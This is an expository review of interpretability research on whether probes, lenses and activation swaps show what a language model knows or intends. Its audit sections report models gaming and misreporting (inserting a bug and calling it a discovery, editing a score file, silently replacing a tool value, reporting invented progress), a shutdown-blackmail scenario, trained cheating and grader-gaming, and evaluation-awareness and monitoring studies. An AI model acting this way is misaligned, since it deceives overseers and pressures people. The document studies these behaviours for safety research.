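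### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Other probes predict, before a model answers a question, whether it will be correct. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) separated questions that three models could answer from questions that they got wrong in all eight attempts, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. Question length alone reached at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity at most 0.60. The label is only "known" or "unknown", so a probe can predict it even if the vector doesn't contain the answer. The questions also came from the two extremes, which are easier to separate than a set that includes facts the model only partly knows.

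The kind of question can account for much of such a result. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the share of correct answers in three groups of questions was 62%, 33% and 20%, so the group alone was a good predictor of whether an answer was correct. Hidden states added 2.4 percentage points to the best baseline built from the prompt, but on questions about obscure subjects they did 2.5 points worse than it.

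*Masked by Consensus* (2026) suggests a way to separate features of the question from the state of a particular model. It trains a probe on one model's vectors to predict whether a different model will answer correctly. If this probe does as well as one trained on the second model's own vectors, both probes may rely only on information any model could extract from the question, such as its topic or the type of entity. If the probe trained on the second model's own vectors does better, that would suggest those vectors contain information specific to that model, such as whether it has retrieved a fact.

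Even a signal specific to retrieval may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. The vectors for some false answers largely overlapped with those for true ones. If a model recalls a lot about Michael Jordan but gives the wrong birthplace, its internal states might be much like those of a model that gives the right one.

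### Hidden knowledge

Probes that rank possible answers to the same question come closest to testing for a resolved answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer of the same type:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Both answers in a pair belong to the expected category, so recognising the category does not help tell them apart. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score computed from its internal vectors gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

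One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's output probabilities put "BMW" first and ranked three of the pairs correctly. The model's judgments, when it was asked about each answer, ranked five correctly, and a probe trained on other questions ranked all eight correctly.

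Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best score from the outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A probe can still use shortcuts when the answers it compares are of the same type. Gekhman and colleagues took the wrong answers from the model's own samples, and when no sample matched the reference answer, they added the reference answer by hand. The right and wrong answers might differ in style, or the right ones might be better-known names. A probe given each answer without its question would show how much such differences help.

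*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) uses a task in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. Every wrong position is the right one for another list of moves, so a baseline probe given only the positions cannot beat chance, and it scored exactly 0.5. With short lists, a probe on the model's vectors reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between "yes" and "no". With lists too long for the model to follow, the two figures fell to 0.58 and 0.54.

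The same researchers found that much apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe tested on forms of argument absent from its training separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. But the model's own logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no" reached 0.89. In the earlier notation, this difference is

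z_yes(x) − z_no(x) = (b_yes − b_no) + [s_yes(x) − s_no(x)]

The model favored "yes" by default, and by so much that differences between conclusions never changed its answer to "no". This constant lead did not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Moving the threshold by one fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the model's internal vectors. The model had therefore already used information to rank the conclusions that its default "yes" answers hid.

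Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing a probe with everything a researcher could learn without it, including from the output scores and the text of the answer. When models wrote their own answers instead of choosing "yes" or "no", a baseline that used ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new kinds of question.

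## Evidence from changing activations

To test whether a model's later layers use what a probe or lens recovers from a vector, researchers change the vector while the model runs and see how the output changes. Replacing one country with another in the vector helps tell an expected category from a resolved answer, because the category stays the same. If the output changes to match the new country, the later layers must have been using the particular country, not just the expectation of some country.

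### What a swap holds fixed

Gurnee and colleagues make these exchanges, or *swaps*, with the J-lens. At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, which points in the direction that most raises that token's score on average. Let v_s be the vector for "Italy" (the source) and v_t the vector for "Spain" (the target), and let V be the matrix with these two vectors as its columns. The swap is

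c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the amounts c_s and c_t of the two vectors that together come closest to h, and σ exchanges these amounts. Multiplying out gives

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The swap therefore moves the activation only along the difference between the two vectors. Splitting each country's vector into a shared part g and a specific part u, as before, gives

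v_Spain − v_Italy = (g + u_Spain) − (g + u_Italy) = u_Spain − u_Italy

The shared part, g, cancels, so the activation still represents "some country" as strongly as before. In practice the cancellation is approximate, because one country's vector may contain more of g than another's.

The swap's effect also depends on the factor c_s − c_t. An activation that represents only the expected category should contain about as much of Spain as of Italy, so the factor is close to zero and the swap does almost nothing. But if the model favours Italy by default, c_s is larger than c_t and the swap can still work. A successful swap therefore shows that later layers use the member's identity, but not that the model retrieved that member because of the prompt's subject.

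Gurnee and colleagues, for example, had Sonnet 4.5 think of a sport. It chose soccer, but after they swapped soccer for rugby in its activations, it reported "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. However, each swap only replaced one default with another, and a vector chosen for its effect on the word "rugby" can also be expected to make the model write "rugby". A swap is more informative when the swapped concept is an intermediate step towards the answer.

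### Swapping an unspoken step

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the output. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. If later layers had used only the category "animal", the replacement should not have changed the answer to the number of legs on an ant.

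The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", also changed the model's answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen such relations, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, including 42 of 48 for countries but none of the 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101.

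One objection is that the vector for "ant" might contain a little of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check this, the researchers swapped the intermediate step over different ranges of layers and compared the results with swaps of the answer, such as 8 for 6. If swapping the intermediate step worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

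### Whether Paris is a sum

Neel Nanda, who also co-wrote the Colosseum study, considers another explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", "champagne" could activate a general "Frenchness" while "capital" activates a direction for capital cities, and the two could add up to Paris. This resembles the additive pattern in Pythia-2.8b. On this account, the expected category is one of two contributions made in parallel, and the model doesn't need to identify France and then look up its capital.

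Write f for Frenchness, q for its Chinese counterpart, k for "is a country" and p for "is a capital". Then

v_France = f + k, v_Paris = f + p

v_China = q + k, v_Beijing = q + p

v_China − v_France = q − f = v_Beijing − v_Paris

Swapping the countries and swapping the capitals would then move the activation in the same direction, so the two swaps should work about equally well at the same layers. Nanda thinks this account is unlikely because Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the layers where the model was probably still working out the answer, swapping the intermediate step worked much better than swapping the answer.

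Nanda's team got a different result on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping the intermediate step had a weak effect, but when the team looked more closely, swapping the answer "strictly dominated". On some prompts Nanda inspected, the two swaps were about equally effective. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are related in the way the additive account requires. The team also failed to reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of experimental errors or the model's weaker abilities. The additive account may therefore be right for some familiar facts in some models, even if it doesn't explain the typical result on Sonnet 4.5.

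Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, had more success with the same Qwen model. Their two-step swaps worked 52% of the time, although the model answered only 63% of the questions correctly without a swap. Their swaps across different relations worked 42% of the time, compared with 40% in the original study. But these rates don't show which of the two accounts is right, because replacing Frenchness with its Chinese counterpart would also turn Paris into Beijing. The useful comparison is between swapping the step and swapping the answer at the same layer.

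Evidence from features has the same limitation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automated method found a group of features for the state or country in 97 of the questions. Suppressing the group made the right capital less likely and amplifying it made it more likely, as both accounts predict.

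The results of a decision task are harder to explain by addition. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these concepts between the two prompts changed the model's choice from A to B and from B to A. "Switch" has no obvious lasting association with the letter B that could have the same role as Frenchness, and Nanda found this example particularly convincing.

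### Which part of a vector affects the answer

As an alternative to J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues made a probe vector for each intermediate concept. For China, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. Varying the question makes the vector less likely to contain one particular answer, such as Beijing.

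They then split each probe vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the probe vector's variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer to match the new concept, over 90 two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer matched the new concept |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-lens part of the probe vectors | 61% |
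| Remainder of the probe vectors | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original values | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers stopped it from changing the J-lens part in later layers. Much of what distinguishes China from other countries in the activations therefore had little influence on the answer except through the J-lens part. A classifier could use that information to identify China with high accuracy, even though the model hardly relied on it for these questions.

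The split alone does not rule out the additive account. A combination of 25 words could include several associated with China, so the part that matters may not represent only the country.

### A blend of two countries

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how a model settles on one member of a category by mixing two country names at the input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the name's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) with

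(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

When α is 0 the model reads country B, and when α is 1 it reads country A. The category is the same throughout, and only the member varies. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and measured how far each layer's activation had moved from its value for B towards its value for A:

share = (h(α) − h(0))·(h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

In early layers, this share rose smoothly with α. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them. The sharpening is not an artifact of the J-lens, because this measurement does not use it.

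At the most ambiguous mixture, an average share of 0.5 across sentences could mean that the model's activation was midway between A and B in every sentence, or that it was close to A in half of them and close to B in the rest. In early layers, the individual shares clustered around 0.5. By about halfway through the model, most of the shares measured along J-lens directions were close to 0 or 1, while many of those for the rest of the activation were still near 0.5. Wang and Reid found a similarly sharp transition in Qwen 3.6 27B, where the share went from 10% to 90% as α changed by only 0.10.

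The experiment shows a model settling on one member of a category while the category stays constant. But the blended name is part of the input, so the result concerns which country the model has read. It does not show that a model settles at the same depth on a country it has to retrieve, such as the one where the Colosseum is located.

### Texas at two tokens

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step in naming Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Zahedi and colleagues tested whether Gemma-3-4B-it uses a similar step, with 46 questions about US cities and 51 about cities elsewhere. They analysed the 25 US and 30 non-US questions that the model answered correctly. In most of its errors, the model gave the correct state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa and "Switzerland" for Zurich.

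In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the word "state" comes before "Dallas", so state names could become more likely at "Dallas" simply because a state is the expected category. To control for this, the researchers also tracked a state that belonged to another question, such as California. At the city token, the right state was among the J-lens's top five words from a median of layer 7 of 34, while the control state never was, a difference that the expected category alone can't explain.

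At the last token, "is", the correct state entered the top five at a median of layer 23 and the capital at layer 27. The control state was in the top five for at most 16% of questions at any layer. On the Dallas question, the top word at this token was "capitol" at layer 15, then alternated between "city" and "Illinois" from layer 17 to layer 23. It became "Texas" at layer 25 and "Austin" at layer 31. Illinois has no special connection with Dallas, so its appearance probably reflected an expectation of some state.

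The researchers then replaced the state with another question's state. Their swap differs slightly from the earlier one:

h′ = h − (h·d_o)d_o + s|h·d_o|d_n

Here d_o and d_n are directions of length 1 for the old and new words, and s is the strength, which was 4 in these tests. The table shows how often the model then gave the capital of the new state or country. The city-token results come from layer 21 for US cities and layer 18 for the others.

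| Edit | US cities | Cities elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token (J-lens) | 92% | 98% |
| Same swap with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself, such as Dallas for Oakland | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token (J-lens) | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random edits never produced the new capital. Swapping the state worked better than swapping the city, which suggests that later layers depend on the state more directly than on the city's name.

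Replacing the whole activation at the city token with the one from the same question about another city changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. The same replacement at the last token changed the answer only from layer 25 onward. By layer 25, the information needed to answer had apparently reached the last token.

Texas was readable at the last token too, but swapping it for California there made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token. The successful swaps are good evidence that the model uses the state at the city token. The failed swaps are weaker evidence that it doesn't use the copy, because in a separate test J-lens directions could not reliably set the last token's output until layers 22 to 30. The swap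 strength of 4 may also matter. If the Texas and California directions share a component for "state", the edit removes one portion of that component and adds four, which could itself push the model to name a state.

For cities outside the US, the capital became readable at the last token at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of questions, whereas for US cities the state came first in 92%. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised a direct link from city to capital. But swapping the country changed 98% of the answers, which should not happen if the model goes from Zurich to Bern without using Switzerland. The additive account could explain both results. If the vectors for Switzerland and Bern have a large part in common, they will tend to become readable together, and changing one will affect the other. Swapping the capitals at the city token and comparing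 the layers at which the country and capital swaps work would test this.

### Readable in four tasks, used in two

Whether a model uses a readable concept can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named, and set four kinds of task. They then swapped the name of the language across the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap from Spanish to French, the results were:

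| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it did) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout in all four tasks. Across eight passages, the language's name was about equally readable in each task, but the output changed to match the swap almost every time in the first two tasks and hardly ever in the other two.

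To continue the passage, the model has to predict Spanish words, so it must represent the language in a form that the swap did not change. It could take the language directly from the passage, since the swap covered only the question. The word "Spanish" in the readout correctly describes the kind of word that comes next, but the model does not seem to use the representation behind that readout to predict the word.

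The line-length experiment described earlier shows the same difference between tasks. When the model had to report the length, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from "46" to "65". When it had to give the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". The swap did not affect where the model broke the lines.

A model may even use a member of the category to avoid giving it as the answer. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France, and the model had to name either the country described or a country *not* described. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from the earlier of the layers where the J-lens is informative hardly affected the first task, but it made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake in the second. Removing it from later layers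 made "France" less likely in both tasks. A high rank for "France" may therefore mean that the model has identified the country described, even when the correct output is a different one.

A model can also consider members of a category and then drop them while it reasons in writing. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. They replaced the activation just before the model mentioned one candidate with the activation from before a mention of a second. The model then mentioned the second candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. It almost never did so when the replacement came from another mention of the first candidate or was random noise of the same size. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement.

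Han and colleagues point out that the first effect is largely expected, because an activation just before a word must contain what the model needs to write it. The experiment was also exploratory, but it shows that an edit can control which member the model names next without changing its final choice.

### Edits that succeed by another route

An edit can create an activation that the model would never produce by itself, and later layers may then respond through connections that normally have no effect. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing part of an activation can succeed through such connections, though Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is in practice. Grant and colleagues found that several intervention methods commonly produce unnatural activations, some of which are harmless.

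If editing one direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation at the same place, the model probably does not use that direction in the same way when it runs normally. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives an example from Makelov and colleagues. Changing one direction in an MLP reduced the difference between two logits by 46.7%, while replacing the MLP's whole output changed it by only 8%.

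In the Dallas test, swapping the state at the city token worked about as often as copying the whole activation from a question about another city. In Zahedi and colleagues' simpler test, where the prompt named a country and the model gave its capital, swaps worked for 73% of pairs and copying for 99%. Neither result suggests that the swap had an unnaturally large effect, but they do not prove that it worked through the model's usual route.

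### Why a failed swap proves little

A swap can fail because the J-lens has no good vector for the concept, as with names that take several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues could not change the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer by swapping the vectors for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven". They then made a vector for each full name by averaging activations from passages leading up to the name and correcting for what those passages shared with passages leading up to other words. Swapping these vectors changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

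Single-token words can cause the same problem. Zahedi and colleagues swapped words in prompts that asked for an antonym or a French translation, and at most 7% of the swaps worked. Copying the whole activation from the new word worked 80–88% of the time, so the activation contained the information. The J-lens ranked these words poorly at their own tokens, especially words with many meanings, such as "flat". The researchers suggest that averaging over many contexts blurs the vectors of such words.

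The zero success rate for numbers in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment has at least two possible explanations. The model may do these calculations without the representations that the J-lens finds, or its working representation of a number may not match the vector for the number's token. Under either explanation, the failure does not show that the model has identified the answer as a number without computing which one.

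Later layers can also undo an edit. Wang and Reid tested Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. When they swapped a concept only during the second pass, 21% of the swaps worked. In the failed swaps, the new answer's median rank fell from 7 at the end of the second pass to 44 at the end of the fourth, and the original answer returned to first place. Swapping in every pass from the second onwards raised the success rate to 38%.

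A failed edit is more informative if the same kind of edit works elsewhere under the same conditions. Han and colleagues checked for this when they tried to steer their model with a direction taken from a probe. The edit changed none of 400 answers even at the position of the final answer, where it should have had an obvious effect, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment about whether the model had already chosen its answer.

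## When a reading is taken as knowledge or intent

People often describe a reading from an intermediate layer by saying that the model knew or was planning something. This description can combine five claims, each of which requires evidence that the previous one does not.

| Claim | Evidence it needs beyond the claim before |
|---|---|
| The model expects a kind of answer | Country names as a group become more likely |
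| A particular answer is readable | "Italy" outscores other countries, and its lead depends on the landmark |
| The model uses that answer | Replacing Italy with Spain changes a later result, such as the capital the model names |
| The model knows the answer | The answer is true, rests on more than a cue in the name, and holds up in other tasks |
| The model intends to act on it | The content predicts what the model does in matched situations, and changing the content changes the action |

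The last three claims also don't always imply one another in the reverse direction. A model can know something it isn't currently using, and it can act on something false.

### Confident answers about unfamiliar subjects

Suppose someone asks a model which country Castello Vermona is in. The castle is made up, but the question still calls for a country and the name sounds Italian. If the sound of the name gives "Italy" a lead of 5 logits over each of 39 other countries, Italy gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 39), or about 79%, of the probability assigned to countries. A stored fact that gave Italy the same lead would produce the same percentage.

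The model will decline to answer only if the opening words of a refusal score higher than the country names. Brzezinka's steering experiments showed that this is less likely when the model treats a name as familiar. Zucchet and colleagues found that training can also make a model overconfident about people who don't appear in its training data.

In a longer answer, the same thing can happen with every detail. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to accept any statement placed inside a special tag in the prompt. One such statement was that Tom Hanks had retired from acting to run a pottery business in Maine. When asked about upcoming films, a Qwen3-8B model trained this way added that the business was called Hanks Pottery and was in Waldoboro. The prompt contained neither detail. It called for a business name and a town in Maine,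 and the model supplied plausible ones. A lens might well rank "Waldoboro" far above other towns, and swapping it for another town might change the rest of the answer. The first three claims could then be true even though there was no fact for the model to know.

Training on false documents can also make a model more willing to accept names it has never seen. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things such as the "Ondari River" were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" less than 1% of the combined probability of the two words. Models trained on documents about a single false fact gave it 34% on average. For things that exist, the figure stayed at about 95%.

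Evidence of knowledge therefore has to include accuracy on subjects whose names give no clue to the answer. It should also include tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it. Sutradhar and Roger used several such tasks, including debugging code whose correct fix depends on the planted statement. They also told the model twice that it was wrong and checked whether it changed its answer. These tests measure how firmly a model holds a statement, even a false one, so the truth of the answer still has to be checked separately.

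### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

On about nine in ten retrieval questions, Zahedi and colleagues could read the right answer before the model wrote any reasoning. The reasoning may still have contributed, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a model's early answer is right on 60 of 100 questions. After reasoning, the model keeps those 60 answers and corrects 30 of the other 40. A study of the 90 questions it finally gets right would find the answer readable early in 60 of them, or 67%, even though the reasoning raised accuracy from 60% to 90%. Limiting the study to correct final answers also excludes any cases in which the reasoning replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

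Even when the early answer is right, the model may work it out again in writing and rely on the written version. Testing this requires changing either the early answer or the written reasoning, and both may turn out to influence the final answer to the same question. If a researcher alters a step of the reasoning and the final answer changes to match, the reasoning influenced it. If swapping the early answer changes the final one while the reasoning stays the same, the early answer had its own influence.

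Neel Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that reasoning also gives a model more steps to work with. The extra steps matter most on hard problems, where a single pass through the layers may not be enough.

A model's final answer sometimes differs from its written work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, includes two such transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model repeatedly derived the correct answer to a geometry problem, 24, but gave 48 as its final answer. In the other, a rigged calculator returned 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the difference. No one could have predicted either result solely from when an answer became readable.

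### What a word in the readout can refer to

A similar mistake occurs with intent. If "blackmail" appears in a readout, the text may be about blackmail, or the situation may offer an opportunity for it. The model may also have classified some action as blackmail, or it may be planning to commit it. "Fake" and "trick" are just as ambiguous. A situation can make related words appear in the readout even if the model has not chosen any of the actions they name, much as "is in the country of" makes country names appear.

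The J-lens makes this harder to resolve because it gives a list of words without grammar and, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, does not show how the concepts relate to each other. "Fake" next to "results" could mean that the model distrusts the results it was given or that it is about to make some up.

Changing one detail of the text can distinguish a judgement from the topic. In one example, a user reported taking either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and said the pain was gone. At the word "is" in the user's sentence, the J-lens gave "safe" for the ordinary dose and "dangerous" for the overdose. The topic was the same, so the difference must depend on the dose. The corresponding base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, gave words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

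Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a larger scale in *Silent Alarm*, comparing 313 dangerous requests with 320 harmless ones that sounded alarming. At the last token of each prompt, they counted how many of the J-lens's top 100 words in each layer were on a list of words about safety, refusal and illegality, then added up the counts over all layers.

To measure how well the count separated the two groups, they used the AUC, which earlier sections called AUROC. If s₁ is the count for a random dangerous request and s₀ the count for a random harmless one, then

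AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

If two dangerous requests score 5 and 3, and two harmless ones score 4 and 1, the dangerous request scores higher in three of the four dangerous-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect separation would give 1, and chance would give 0.5.

The AUC was about 0.97 or higher in four of the six models, so alarming vocabulary alone cannot explain the safety words. But the two groups came from different datasets, and differences in style may have raised the AUC.

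Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B had almost the same AUC, but Qwen refused 75% of the dangerous requests and Gemma refused 96%. In Gemma, words on a list meant to show willingness to comply were also more common for dangerous requests, with an AUC of 0.66. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary of polite refusals. Anyone who took those words as a sign of intent would have wrongly expected Gemma to comply with the dangerous requests.

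### The audit cases

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to six cases from safety audits of Anthropic's models.

| Situation | Some of the J-lens words | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down | leverage, threat, survival, fake, fictional | Attempted no blackmail in 180 runs |
| Opus 4.5 receives made-up search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team | fake, injection, fraud, poison | Ignored them and reported invented research progress |
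| Opus 4.6 fails to find a software bug | panic, fake | Added a bug and presented it as a discovery |
| Opus 4.6 has to improve a system's performance score | manipulation, realistic | Edited the score file |
| Opus 4.6 gets a wrong value from a tool | hiding, secret | Replaced it without saying so |
| Opus 4.6 has another AI agent approve its action | fake, fraud, unsafe | Treated the approval as a human's |

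In the blackmail case, the words changed as the story progressed. "Scandal" appeared at the emails about the affair, "shutdown" and "preservation" at the announcement, and "leverage", "murder" and "solution" just before the model's turn. Gurnee and colleagues take the last group to mean that the model was considering coercion. Since the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, the words are poor evidence of a settled plan. They could reflect the opportunity for blackmail or only the topic. Testing a version of the story in which the person having the affair had no say over the shutdown would help separate these, because it would remove the opportunity while keeping the topic.

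"Fake" and "fictional" are easier to interpret because the researchers intervened on them, removing the J-lens directions for these and related words, such as "scenario" and "simulation". The model then stated that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most of the altered runs, it still declined and gave ethical reasons. The result suggests that the model had judged the situation to be artificial and that this judgement helped prevent blackmail.

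Nanda considers the experiment confounded, because removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write words like "test", and writing that it is being tested influences what a model does next. But Nanda still expects a real effect, because the unmodified model did not attempt blackmail in any of the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention the test. If not mentioning the test were the whole explanation, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, based on the rate in the altered runs. This comparison is rough, since runs where the model happened not to mention the test may differ in other ways.

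In the search-results case, "injection" fits a judgement that someone had planted the results, since a prompt injection is text planted in a model's input to manipulate it. The word is unlikely to be the topic of the results, which were about Anthropic's research. Gurnee and colleagues say that this judgement led the model to leave the results out of its answer, but they did not test that step by removing it.

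In the four Opus 4.6 cases, the model did roughly what the words in the readout describe. "Fake" appeared as the model wrote "add", before its own text contained any word about deception, so the readout was not just repeating that text. The word could still be a judgement about the action instead of part of a plan to deceive. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned the wrong value, and the researchers attribute it to instructions that described tool calls as private. None of the four cases has a matched run in which the model behaved honestly.

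The researchers had better controls for two models that other groups had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "trick" and "secretly" were common at the start of its reply and almost absent in a baseline model given the same prompts. This rules out the topic of the prompt as the cause, but not the topic of the training, because the words were already common after the model was trained on synthetic documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning on the coding tasks. They became more common during reinforcement learning, which fits a growing disposition to cheat. A model trained on documents that describe and condemn the same cheating would be a useful comparison.

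The other model had learned to please the automated graders used in training by exploiting their supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts but never in a baseline model's. They appeared even when the model was asked for 17 times 23, a question with no bias to exploit. The words therefore reflect something the model learned in training, but on that question they can hardly be a plan for the answer.

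### Finding hypotheses and confirming them

Nanda thinks the J-lens is clearly useful for finding hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them, and expects many false positives. Nanda found two cases among the most impressive. One was the search-results case, because it had not occurred to Nanda on first reading that the model might have recognised a prompt injection. The other was the grader-pleasing model, because many researchers had needed some time to uncover its objective. Nanda adds that training a model in this way may make it think about its narrow subject all the time, which would make the objective easier to find than in an ordinary model.

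The other cases were less persuasive. Nanda suspects that the misalignment of the model that cheated on coding tasks is easy to detect in other ways, and regards the Opus 4.6 cases as circumstantial evidence that monitoring for hidden deception could work. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that monitoring might be limited, because a well-practised misbehaviour might not involve the representations the J-lens reads, and a plan whose main concept has no single-token name might not show up clearly.

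An automated investigator used J-lens readouts to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. In one transcript, the model saw a reward function that favored even numbers, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model answered 42. The lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but the investigator could not establish from these words that the model had registered that its answer met a hidden goal. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 on this transcript, compared with 10 when it had a tool that describes vectors in sentences. That tool had an advantage because the correct answers came from the study that introduced it.

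### Word lists for evaluation awareness

Gurnee and colleagues built a score that treats "fictional" and "simulation" as signs of test awareness. It is the average log-probability that the J-lens gives these two words, minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "bicycle". When they rewrote test prompts to look like real use, the average score fell in all eleven sets of prompts. They warn that "fictional" might also appear in an ordinary conversation about novels.

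The score had an AUC of 0.85 when compared with the sentence-writing tool, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. False positives would still be a problem at this scale. For example, a threshold that caught 70% of the flagged positions and 15% of the others would give about 139 correct alarms and 14,000 false ones. The tool's flags may also be wrong, so agreement with it is limited evidence.

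Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model with a more direct label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they think they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning while still producing the symbol. They asked whether a reading taken before the answer could predict the symbol.

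Their version of the fixed list, with "fictional", "simulation" and 100 control words, had a median AUC of 0.53 across four sets of prompts. A score based on two longer lists did better, at 0.72. It subtracted the probability of deployment words, such as "customer" and "production", from that of evaluation words, such as "exam" and "benchmark". The table shows the results just before the model began its reasoning.

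| Prompts | Fixed list | Difference between two lists |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The 0.72 may be somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best of 22 ways of scoring the readout at the best of 11 positions. On BBH, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97, so a lens could do well there by detecting the format. Trained probes and a model that answers questions about activations were no more reliable. The best probe's median was 0.66, and directions unrelated to evaluation sometimes reached about 0.69 at the same position.

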